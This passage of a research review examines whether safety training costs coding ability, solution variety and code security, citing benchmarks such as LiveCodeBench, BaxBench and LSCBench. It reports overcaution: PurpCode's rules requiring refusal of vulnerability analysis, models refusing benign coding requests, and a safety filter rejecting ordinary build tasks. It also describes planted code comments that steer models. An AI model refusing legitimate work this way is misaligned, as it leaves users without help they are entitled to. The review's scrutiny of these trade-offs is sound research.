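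Xue and Mirzasoleiman think refusing is a simple behaviour that a model can learn from a small change, whereas ordinary training also alters parameters that reasoning depends on. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that damage to an old skill grows as the update's rank exceeds what the new behaviour needs, and shrinks as the old skill becomes more complex. The theory predicts that LoRA protects simpler skills less well. They tested this on a small instruction-tuned model without reasoning training, using instruction following as the skill to protect, and LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and instruction following. Their coding result may therefore not apply to instruct models that don't reason at length.

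Even this design leaves the cause of the coding loss uncertain. Training on thousands of refusals teaches a model to refuse, but it also trains the model heavily on one narrow kind of answer. The loss might come from that narrow training rather than from learning to refuse.

An experiment by Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, suggests that the style of the training answers matters a lot. They trained two reasoning models on 40,000 requests, slightly more than half of them benign. Two versions of the training data had the same requests but different answers. One had answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning. The other had safe answers from a reasoning model, including its chain of thought. The last column of the table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the StrongReject collection that got a safe response.

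| Model | Answers in the safety data | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | no safety data | 39.0 | 38.9 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| R1-7B | GPT-3.5 | 62.2 | 48.9 | 14.5 | 95.2 |
| R1-7B | long reasoning | 63.4 | 49.7 | 39.6 | 53.4 |
| R1-8B | no safety data | 45.1 | 28.3 | 40.4 | 46.6 |
| R1-8B | GPT-3.5 | 51.2 | 28.6 | 17.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-8B | long reasoning | 54.9 | 29.9 | 40.5 | 62.3 |

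After training on the GPT-3.5 answers, both models lost more than half their score on LiveCodeBench, the collection of recent competition problems. Yet their HumanEval scores rose, by 23 points for the 7B model, so testing on HumanEval alone would have made safety training appear to improve coding. The models probably learned to answer without much thinking, which competition problems require but HumanEval's short exercises don't. The original models scored so low on the short exercises that they were probably failing for some other reason, such as rambling or bad formatting.

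The long-reasoning data left LiveCodeBench scores almost unchanged but improved safety much less. After that training, the 7B model still gave unsafe responses to nearly half of the harmful requests. To find out how much of the 25-point loss came from refusals, Jiang and colleagues would have needed a third version of the data, with brief answers to harmless requests only. My guess is that most of the loss would remain, but nobody in these studies ran that test.

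The evidence on long reasoning is also mixed. *Safety Tax* found a significant drop in reasoning after training on the same SafeChain data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave the better balance.

Further training can lower coding scores even when it has nothing to do with safety. Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, compared two methods of preference training, direct preference optimization and BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate the best of several of its own answers. They applied both methods to the base and instruct variants of five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. For correctness, each training pair consisted of a program that passed its tests and one that failed. They built separate pairs for qualities such as readability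 and style, and none of the data taught refusal.

The base version of Llama 3 8B improved from 37.2 to 53.0 on HumanEval with direct preference optimization, but its instruct variant fell from 61.0 to 56.1. Most of that drop happened before the preference optimization, during supervised training on only the passing programs. The instruct variant of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B stayed at 85.4. Training on correct programs can lower an instruct model's score by about five points, so a similar drop after safety training isn't good evidence that refusals caused it.

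The cleanest design would train two models from scratch that differ only in their alignment data, but this takes a lot of computing. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did it in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models, using about 20,000 hours of processor time per run. When stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems made up roughly 1 percent of the training text, the average score across seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 points. However, that text depicts AI systems making good choices rather than refusing harmful requests, and the average doesn't show how coding ability changed.

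Many studies of the safety tax don't test coding. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce the tax, lists tests of factual knowledge, science and instruction following, but none of programming. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) limits training to changes that should leave general abilities intact, and reports minimal losses on coding for a 7B instruct model. Nearly all of this work uses small models, and Bai and colleagues warned that results from small models can be misleading, since their small models lost ability while their large ones gained.

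### Harmful requests written as code

Safety training on ordinary prose may not teach a model to recognise harm in requests written as code, and skill at programming doesn't make up for this. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, found that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B caused harm much less often than Qwen3.7-Max, though they scored about equally well on matching tests of ability. The paper concludes that coding agents need their own safety training.

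Developers therefore add malicious coding requests to the training data, usually with ordinary programming tasks to preserve the model's general coding ability. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* warns that focusing too hard on a narrow set of safety signals can degrade this ability. *MOCHA* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama models with LoRA on safety data mixed with 10,000 generic coding tasks. PurpCode's data also covers requests to complete or edit existing code.

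Harmlessness training can still make a coding model refuse legitimate requests. The rules that Liu and colleagues used to generate PurpCode's training examples forbid explaining how to carry out an attack, "including identifying code vulnerabilities". They also forbid showing insecure code, even to teach people what to avoid. If the user's own code contains a vulnerability, the instructions call for a refusal. A model that followed these rules literally would refuse to help a hospital engineer who pastes in a database query and asks whether an attacker could abuse it.

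The finished model is more flexible than its rules. In one published example, a user asks how to improve a networking program, and the model recommends fixes after detecting that the program accepts unchecked data. But in another, a user asks for a script that sends an email and says it should ignore security measures, and the model refuses outright. A refusal like this would also leave a programmer who wants a quick script for a closed test network without any help.

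Some training methods reduce a model's usefulness far more. Liu and colleagues also trained the 14B model with SafeCoder, an earlier method for secure code generation. The resulting model answered only 26.3 percent of the benign requests that sound malicious, and its HumanEval+ score fell from 79.9 to 48.8. It also refused most of the harmless prompts in two general tests, so some of the HumanEval+ failures may have been refusals.

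PurpCode scores well on refusal tests that use basic security questions, ordinary coding requests and requests that only sound malicious. These scores don't show how it would treat security professionals. Its rules prohibit providing working exploits, so refusing a penetration tester who needs one would count as a success.

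## Repeated-sampling tests of solution variety

Most of the coding scores so far count only a model's first attempt at each problem. Training can raise such a score yet leave the model unable to solve some problems it used to solve occasionally, because it has learned to repeat one approach. Researchers check for this by sampling many programs for each problem and testing whether any of them works. Nearly all of these studies examine training aimed at correct answers or at answers people prefer, so they apply to harmlessness training only by analogy.

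### Pass@k and how to estimate it

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes all of a problem's tests. To estimate it for a problem, researchers draw more programs than they need, run all of them, and calculate

*pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).*

As in the formula for pass@1, *n* is the number of programs drawn and *c* is the number that pass. *k* is the number of attempts allowed, which can't be more than *n*. *C(n, k)* is the number of possible sets of *k* programs from the *n*, and *C(n−c, k)* is the number of those sets that contain only failures. If one of four programs passes and *k* is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 0.5. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

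Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@k as 1 − (1 − *c/n*)ᵏ, where *c/n* is the observed success rate, gives too low a result on average. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so the true pass@2 is 0.75, and a researcher draws two programs. There is a 25 percent chance that neither passes, a 50 percent chance that one does and a 25 percent chance that both do. The simple formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages to 0.625. The estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages to the true value of 0.75.

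A test with only two problems can show how pass@1 and pass@k disagree. Suppose a base model solves each problem 30 percent of the time, while a tuned model solves the first problem 90 percent of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The probability that all ten of the base model's programs fail on a given problem is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. With ten attempts, the tuned model is almost certain to solve the first problem, but its average success rate can't go above 0.50. The tuned model is therefore better for a programmer who asks once and uses the result, while the base model is much better for someone who can generate ten programs and use reliable tests to find one that passes.

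However, a model can have a high pass@k and still be unreliable. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) notes that as *k* grows, the score increasingly shows only whether the model has any chance of success. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a probability of at least τ. In the example, the base model covers both problems at τ = 0.2 and neither at τ = 0.5, while the tuned model covers one problem at both levels.

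### Why training concentrates on a few solutions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model to maximize its average reward. A model that always writes the same working program gets the maximum, because there is no extra reward for a second approach.

Training also tends to widen small differences in how often the model uses each approach. Suppose a model solves a problem with a working loop in 20 percent of its attempts and with a working recursive function (one that calls itself) in 2 percent. Both get the same credit when they appear, but in a group of 16 attempts the loop appears about three times on average, while the recursive version is absent from about 72 percent of groups, so training reinforces the loop far more often. Once nearly every attempt is a working loop, the credits are close to zero and the recursive version stays rare.

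Training can reduce success on hard problems for a different reason. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, those attempts provide no training signal. Training on other problems still changes the model's parameters, which can make already rare correct solutions even less likely.

Preference training has a similar effect. In direct preference optimization, a correct but unusual program can lose probability only because a judge preferred another program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model gets the highest average score by always giving the top-scoring answer. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which preserves some of the starting model's variety.

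Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of variety in answers from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including coding, summarisation and story writing. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the lists were.

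Olmo 3 Think lost 62 percent of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4 percent in preference training, then regained 4 percent in reinforcement learning. A sister model, Olmo 3 Instruct, lost 38, 23 and 5 percent in the same three stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's loss to the use of sample answers from only two models. Supervised fine-tuning was also the stage with the most safety examples, but they made up a small share of the data.

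They also tested versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, which kept 93 percent of the base model's variety on average. On coding tasks, the version trained with pass-or-fail code checks kept 90 percent, while a version trained with more general rewards kept 100 percent. Training with pass-or-fail code checks therefore narrows a model's output, but in Olmo 3 it had a much smaller effect than training the model to imitate sample answers.

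### Yue and colleagues' coding results

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that training with checked rewards can make a model solve fewer problems. For code, it compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M with CodeR1-Zero-Qwen2.5-7B, which other researchers made by training the first model on about 12,000 programming problems. The reward depended only on whether a program passed its tests. Because the starting model was already instruction-tuned, the comparison covers only the last stage of training.

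On 880 problems from LiveCodeBench, pass@1 rose from 23.8 to 28.1 percent after training. But with 128 attempts per problem, the starting model solved about 50 percent and the trained model 42.8 percent, a difference of roughly 60 problems. The starting model's score was still climbing steeply at 128 attempts, while the trained model's was levelling off. The pattern was the same on HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

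The two models mostly solved the same problems. Among the LiveCodeBench problems numbered 400 to 450, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. Both models solved 19 of the problems, the starting model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved one. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but made it lose some of the rarer ones.

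In a separate maths experiment, pass@1 on problems not used in training rose from 10.2 percent for the base model to 25.1 after 150 training steps and 28.3 after 450, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 68.3 and then 63.9. By contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model raised maths scores at both small and large *k*.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* draws a narrower conclusion than its title might suggest. According to answers on the paper's website, it doesn't claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its starting abilities, and larger models and more training data might change the result.

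### Longer training and newer results on code

*ProRL* (2025) tested whether the problem was too little training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after prolonged reinforcement learning but acknowledged some loss on pass@k. *ProRL* suggested that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as maths, and had stopped before the models could explore properly. The number of solvable problems grew most where the starting model was weak.

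This seems to conflict with the maths experiment, in which more training lowered pass@256. But that experiment used only 2,000 training problems, and Yue and colleagues suspected that the model was overfitting to them. After 450 steps, it solved 42.5 percent of the training problems on the first attempt and 28.3 percent of the new ones. Longer training on a larger and more varied set of problems might well have a different effect.

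For code, the clearest early counterexample is *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model that already had strong supervised training. The resulting model did better than the starting model at every *k* from 8 to 128, and with 128 attempts it was still 5 percent ahead on a later version of LiveCodeBench. But on a maths competition, its lead shrank from 8.3 percent with eight attempts to 1.2 percent with 128.

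*AuXSpec* (2026) found a larger gain with a 27-billion-parameter model. The model wrote program specifications, in this case code that checks whether a function's result is right. With up to 256 attempts, the starting model solved 85.7 percent of the problems and the trained model solved 96.3 percent. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model never did, and missed only one that the starting model solved. With eight attempts, the trained model solved more problems than the starting model did with 256. Training seems to have done more than help the model find solutions the starting model could already find, at least at any number of attempts that people are likely to use.

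Chang and colleagues also report that the coding stage of their Amazon recipe raised pass@1 on LiveCodeBench from 68.6 to 75.9 percent and pass@8 from 85.1 to 87.4 percent. The smaller gain at eight attempts suggests that the model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve. Eight attempts are too few to show whether it lost any rare solutions.

Other recent results support Yue and colleagues. *LaDi-RL* (2026) found that a standard reinforcement learning method raised pass@1 on code and maths but did not beat the base model at large *k*. In *PRISM* (2026), reinforcement learning on code lowered an ordinary fine-tuned model's pass@64 on both HumanEval and HumanEval+, at both levels of randomness tested. The same kind of training on maths raised pass@64.

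The model's starting point before reinforcement learning may explain some of the disagreement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a partly pretrained model and found that both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school-level maths problems. When supervised tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more consistent. However, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* and *AuXSpec* both started from supervised models and still improved at large *k*, so the starting point can't be the whole explanation. The evidence on code doesn't support a general rule that checked rewards shrink the set of problems a model can solve.

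### Rewarding a set of attempts

Some of the narrowing comes from what the training rewards, and developers can change that. In the two-problem example, ordinary training would favour the tuned model, because its average success rate per attempt is 45 percent, compared with 30 percent for the base model. If the reward were the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, training would favour the base model, by 0.97 to 0.50. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) takes this approach by rewarding the best attempt in a set. This makes an attempt that succeeds where the others fail more valuable than another copy of a solution the model already has.

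*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a pass@k reward on CodeContests, a collection of about 13,000 competition problems. Under ordinary training, pass@8 clearly declined over time. Training for pass@k gave the best pass@8 score. By mid-2026, the technique was established enough that *DecompRL* (2026), which trains models to break programs into parts, used it as one of its standard baselines.

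Training a model for variety doesn't have to make its first answer worse. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a model for pass@k and then for pass@1. On two sets of image questions, the model's average pass@1 was 64.4 percent, against 63.7 for a model trained only for pass@1, and its pass@k was 80.7 against 78.9. These gains are small, and the tests didn't involve code. In maths, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a method that improved pass@1 while matching or beating the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks.

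### Could success at large k be luck?

Critics of Yue and colleagues argue that a high score at large *k* may result largely from guessing. This is a serious problem in maths because answers in the AIME, a US competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average, but would have about a 64 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

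Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, using another language model to check the reasoning. When only the answer had to be correct, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version as the number of attempts grew. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained version stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, and it had none on a set with many physics problems.

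They also explain how training that only checks answers could improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed reasoning 20 percent, and the model uses each equally often. The average reward is then 0.55. A sound attempt gets an average credit of 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, and a flawed one gets −0.35, so training favours sound reasoning. A model could improve this way while its pass@k stayed the same or fell.

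This objection is weaker for code because, as Yue and colleagues point out, it's nearly impossible to guess a program that passes a full set of tests. They also read a sample of solutions to the hardest maths problems and found that the base model usually had at least one with valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues tested only maths, so their findings with a stricter measure don't overturn the coding results.

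Even so, weak tests can let a wrong program through, as they did with the faulty function for adding up odd numbers. A model with 128 attempts has 128 chances to write a wrong program that the tests miss, and a model that makes more varied mistakes is more likely to write one. But Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern on the more rigorous HumanEval+, so weak tests probably don't explain their result.

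It is harder to decide when to stop sampling. An earlier AceReason model solved four AIME problems that its starting model had not solved in 64 attempts. According to the website for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the starting model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120, with correct reasoning in each case. So the starting model could, in a sense, solve all four, but few users would run 5,120 attempts.

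### Different wording and different behaviour

Two programs can look different but do exactly the same thing. They might use different variable names, or one might use a loop where the other uses recursion. Measures of variety that compare text or structure would count such programs as different.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, separated appearance from behaviour by running the programs. They rewrote 108 competition problems so that each described the input but left the model free to decide what to do with it. One prompt, for example, describes lists of four real numbers and asks for a function that processes them. For each prompt they drew 32 programs and ran them on the same inputs. A program was valid if it ran without errors and always returned something, and two valid programs had the same behaviour if all their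 outputs matched. One of their measures of useful variety is

*number of different valid behaviours / number of programs drawn.*

Suppose a base model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, with 6 different behaviours, and a tuned model writes 28 valid programs out of 32, with 14 different behaviours. The tuned model repeats itself more, since half of its valid programs do something new, compared with three quarters of the base model's. But it produces more distinct working programs, so it scores 0.44 (14/32) and the base model scores 0.19 (6/32).

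Shypula and colleagues compared Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters at different stages of training. Preference-tuned models wrote programs that were more alike in wording and structure than those from models with only supervised tuning. Among valid programs alone, those from preference-tuned models also varied less in behaviour, by 1.31 standard deviations. But these models produced so many more valid programs that their useful variety was still higher, by 0.77 standard deviations.

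These results don't contradict Yue and colleagues, because they come from tasks with no right answer. On an ordinary coding problem, all correct programs behave the same way on the tests. Variety is useful there because a second approach may work where the first fails, and counting different behaviours can't measure that benefit.

Karouzos and colleagues studied ordinary problems and asked how much of the lost variety came from the disappearance of wrong programs rather than from narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing among correct programs accounted for less than 10 percent of the loss on HumanEval and 38 percent on MBPP. A large drop in overall variety can therefore be mostly desirable in a coding model, since training is supposed to remove wrong programs.

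Some of the narrowing still hurt performance. On HumanEval, Olmo 3 Think beat Olmo 3 Instruct with one attempt, 87.7 percent to 81.2, but Instruct led with 16 attempts, 98.2 percent to 95.7. The lead at 16 attempts is only about four problems, and some HumanEval material had leaked into the models' training data. Even so, the reversal shows that a ranking of released models by pass@1 can change when users can try several programs.

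### The analogy with harmlessness training

None of these experiments varied the amount of refusal training and then measured pass@k on code. Some of the models, including the Olmo 3 models, had received safety training, but the experiments compared whole training stages or models trained with different rewards for correct answers, so they can't show how much variety the safety examples removed.

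Safety tuning may reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on output variety, describes safety as a goal that rewards uniform answers. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 percent of the time, an attacker who asks 100 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Developers therefore want the model to refuse practically every time, which means concentrating nearly all the probability on refusals. If the model also came to refuse legitimate security questions this consistently, a defender would gain little from extra attempts.

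In the two-problem example, the second problem might be an exploit-analysis exercise that the tuned model always refuses. The model's pass@10 would still be 0.50, even if tuning had not reduced its skill.

The most direct evidence is still the experiment by Bai and colleagues, in which a model trained to be helpful and harmless kept its lead on HumanEval even with 100 attempts per problem. It didn't show the kind of loss that Yue and colleagues found, though the helpfulness data may have masked a loss caused by the harmlessness data.

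## Security flaws in the code that aligned models write

Most coding tests check only whether a program works, and a working program can still be easy to attack. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily make its code safer, because most insecure code is written in response to harmless requests. For example, a user might ask for a page where customers can upload photos, without mentioning security, and the model might write one that also lets an attacker overwrite files on the server.

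### How researchers count flaws

The method that takes less work is static analysis, in which software searches the code for known bad patterns without running it. Most patterns correspond to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. For *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) built an analyser with 189 patterns for 50 CWE entries in eight programming languages. In C, for example, it can flag a call to `strcpy`, a function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the destination.

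An analyser can flag a pattern that the surrounding code makes harmless. It can also miss a flaw that consists of something absent, such as an administrator's page with no login check. To measure both errors, Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 model outputs per language by hand. Of the outputs that the analyser flagged, 96 percent really were insecure (its precision), and it flagged 79 percent of the insecure ones (its recall). These figures make it possible to correct a raw count:

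*true share of insecure programs = flagged share × precision / recall*

If the analyser flags 30 percent of a model's programs, about 36 percent actually contain security flaws, assuming the analyser's error rates are the same outside the labelled sample.

The other method is to run the program and attack it. A tester might hide a random string in a file that the program should never reveal, then send a file name crafted to expose it. If the string comes back, the flaw is real. This method finds only the flaws that somebody thought to write an attack for. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write new attacks for an existing benchmark, BaxBench, and ran them on the same programs as the original attacks, which experts had written. The new attacks marked more than twice as many programs as insecure. But of 2,227 working programs, they missed 164 insecure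 ones that the experts' attacks had caught, mostly because they didn't test for passwords stored as plain text. A security score from attack tests is therefore an upper limit, since better attacks can only lower it.

False alarms are rarer with this method, but they still happen. Von Arx and colleagues kept an attack only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of a program and failed against a repaired one. They checked 71 of the attacks by hand and found one unsound. They left out attacks that overload a server, because programs often failed these over behaviour that their specifications hadn't settled.

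A model that writes no code passes every security test, as PurpCode found, so the better recent benchmarks give credit only for programs that are secure and also work.

### CyberSecEval's early results

Bhatt and colleagues, who worked at Meta, used their analyser to create the test questions and grade the answers. They searched open-source projects with it for insecure lines of code. For half of the test, they gave the model the ten lines before the insecure one and let it continue. For the other half, a language model turned the passage into a plain request for similar code. The prompts don't mention security, so the test measures what a model does by default.

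Bhatt and colleagues found that seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families wrote insecure code 30 percent of the time on average. Models that were better at coding tended to write insecure code more often, although Code Llama 34B Instruct, the best at coding among the Llama models, did so about 25 percent of the time. The researchers suspected that better models had learned more from their training data, including its bad practices.

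That trend is weaker evidence than it looks. Bhatt and colleagues judged the programs' quality by how closely the text resembled the original code, not by running them, and the original code was in the test because it contained a flaw. A model that reproduced the flawed line would score higher for quality and lower for security, so the scoring method itself creates some of the correlation.

*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found a similar trend by comparing newer models with older ones. GPT-4o wrote flawed code more often than the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and the Llama 3 models did worse than the older Code Llama. However, the paper covers only eight models and cautions that training data and instruction tuning also changed between generations.

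### Scores for code that works and is secure

BaxBench tests whether a model can write the whole server side of a web application. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each to be written in 14 programming frameworks. In von Arx and colleagues' tests, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a working program for 81 percent of the tasks and a working, secure one for 60 percent. Their system then generated 40 new applications, called AutoBaxBench. The same model still produced working programs 83 percent of the time, but only 36 percent were also secure.

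Other benchmarks use real projects. For the SusVibes benchmark, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, gave coding agents 186 feature requests for which human programmers had once written vulnerable code. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 57 percent of the tasks but only 11.8 percent securely, so about four in five of its working solutions had a security flaw. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends the collection to 200 tasks. Endor Labs sells security tools for AI-written code, so it has an interest in bad results, but scores on its benchmark have been rising quickly. The best secure score up to May 2026 was 24 percent. In September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported 37.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported 34.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

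These tasks come from public fixes for publicly disclosed flaws, so a model may remember the fix. Endor Labs looks for signs of this and excludes solutions it judges to be recalled, which can change the ranking. Claude Opus 5 led Fable 5.1 by 46.4 to 41.3 percent before the correction but trailed it by 32.4 to 37.4 percent afterward.

Endor Labs also tells its agents to follow good security practice. The best recent source on code written when nobody mentions security is *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench), by Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026). They started from 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the affected code from each project at three scales: a function, a whole file, and a large part of the project. The agent gets a specification of what the missing code should do, with no hint about security. Security experts rewrote the hidden tests because many of the existing ones checked the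 program's text and would accept a vulnerable program with the right comments added.

Six leading models completed between 73.6 and 91.3 percent of the 450 tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code for 25.1 percent of them. By contrast, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports 86.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a set of 48 tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) |
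|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | 186 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 57 | 11.8 |
| BaxBench | 392 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 60 |
| AutoBaxBench | 560 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83 | 36 |
| Endor Labs' extension of SusVibes | 200 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 |
| Endor Labs' extension of SusVibes | 200 | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 34.1 |
| LSCBench | 450 | Claude Fable 5 | about 90 | 25.1 |
| LSCBench | 450 | GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 |
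| Self-evaluation study | 48 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2 | 86.7 |

The gap between 25 and 87 percent is far too large to come from the models alone. Wu and colleagues picked the hardest vulnerabilities they could find in each language, all in places where a human programmer had already made a mistake. Their result means that a program that works is not necessarily secure, even when a model with extensive safety training wrote it. Because the test cases were so hard, it doesn't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is open to attack.

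Results varied widely by type of flaw. Across the six models, 34.3 percent of attempts were working and secure when the danger was a memory error, where the defence is usually a check right next to the vulnerable code. The figure was 2.4 percent for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into fetching an address the attacker chooses, and 0.7 percent for leaks of private information. Preventing these depends on a policy that the specification never states, such as who may see which data. Wu and colleagues conclude that current agents write secure code as a side effect of writing good code, rather than by anticipating attacks.

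One example is a tool that imports archives of settings files. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote 207 lines of code, tested them, and fixed a bug in how they handled damaged archives. The program passed all 14 functional tests. But Kimi-K3 had used the default method for reading the files, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates, and the program failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted reader and passed every test.

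Existing code may also lead a model to repeat old mistakes. All six models did at least as well on security when rebuilding a large part of a project as when filling in one function, even though they completed fewer of the larger tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function leads the model to recreate the original flaw. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) studies this effect directly.

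Safety measures lowered the score of one model, Fable 5. Anthropic's content-safety system rejected some of its attempts at ordinary requests to build software, and the benchmark counts a missing program as a failure.

### What happens when the user asks for security

Wu and colleagues retested four of the models with an added sentence asking for code "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of GPT-5.6-Sol's programs that were both working and secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent. Two other models gained 15.6 and 16.9 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1. The share of working programs, secure or not, hardly changed. So the models could avoid some of the flaws they had produced by default in the main test. They still failed most tasks, and scores on tasks involving leaks of private information remained among the lowest.

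The same kind of reminder helped much less in two other studies. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, asking Sonnet 5.5 for secure code raised the share of secure programs from 87.1 to 91.2 percent but lowered the share of working ones from 94.2 to 88.8 percent. The share of programs that were both secure and working rose by about one point. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested five older models using formal verification, which looks for a mathematical proof that a flaw can occur. Security instructions lowered the average rate of vulnerable code from 64.8 to 60.8 percent, though Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse with them. The reminder may have helped more in LSCBench because the newer models tested there have more security knowledge to apply.

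### Comparing base and tuned versions of one model

Every model in the recent benchmarks has had safety training as well as other training, so their scores can't show whether the safety training helped. To learn that, researchers would have to give the same security test to a base model and its aligned variant, but published comparisons of this kind are hard to find.

The closest study is *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* by He, Vero and colleagues (2024). They tuned six base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each once on ordinary instruction data and once on the same data plus examples of secure and insecure code, a method they call SafeCoder. To measure security, they sampled 100 programs for each of 60 short tasks, discarded the ones that wouldn't compile, and ran CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, on the rest.

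| Model | Secure code, base (%) | Secure code, ordinary tuning (%) | Secure code, SafeCoder (%) | HumanEval, base | HumanEval, ordinary tuning | HumanEval, SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 55.6 | 62.9 | 92.1 | 14.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| StarCoder-3B | 60.3 | 68.3 | 93.0 | 21.2 | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.0 | 66.6 | 91.2 | 28.6 | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 67.1 | 69.9 | 90.9 | 51.2 | 48.3 | 46.1 |
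| Llama2-7B | 55.8 | 59.2 | 89.2 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5 | 63.1 | 89.6 | 27.2 | 35.2 | 33.7 |

Ordinary tuning made all six models write secure code more often, by 2.8 to 9.6 points. The tuning data consisted of coding exercises for the first three models and conversations with OpenAI and Anthropic chatbots for the others, not harmlessness training. The improvement may come from imitating stronger models, whose code was probably better.

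*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) also compares pairs of base and instruct models, but it measures how often misleading comments planted in the surrounding code steer a model. The attack worked 87.7 percent of the time on DeepSeek-Coder's base model and 85.0 percent on its instruct variant. For Qwen2.5 the figures were 88.4 and 84.7, and for IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro they were 92.3 and 84.1. Tuning helped a little in each pair, but the attack still worked more than 84 percent of the time on every tuned model. The paper concludes that developers have to train and measure secure behaviour as a separate goal.

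In both studies the instruct variants are slightly better than the base models, but the improvement can't be attributed to the refusal data in either one. A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether refusal data has an effect by tuning one model with and without refusal examples and running both versions on a benchmark such as BaxBench. PurpCode is the closest to this among the training experiments, but it mixed refusals with practice in secure coding.

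### Training a model to write secure code

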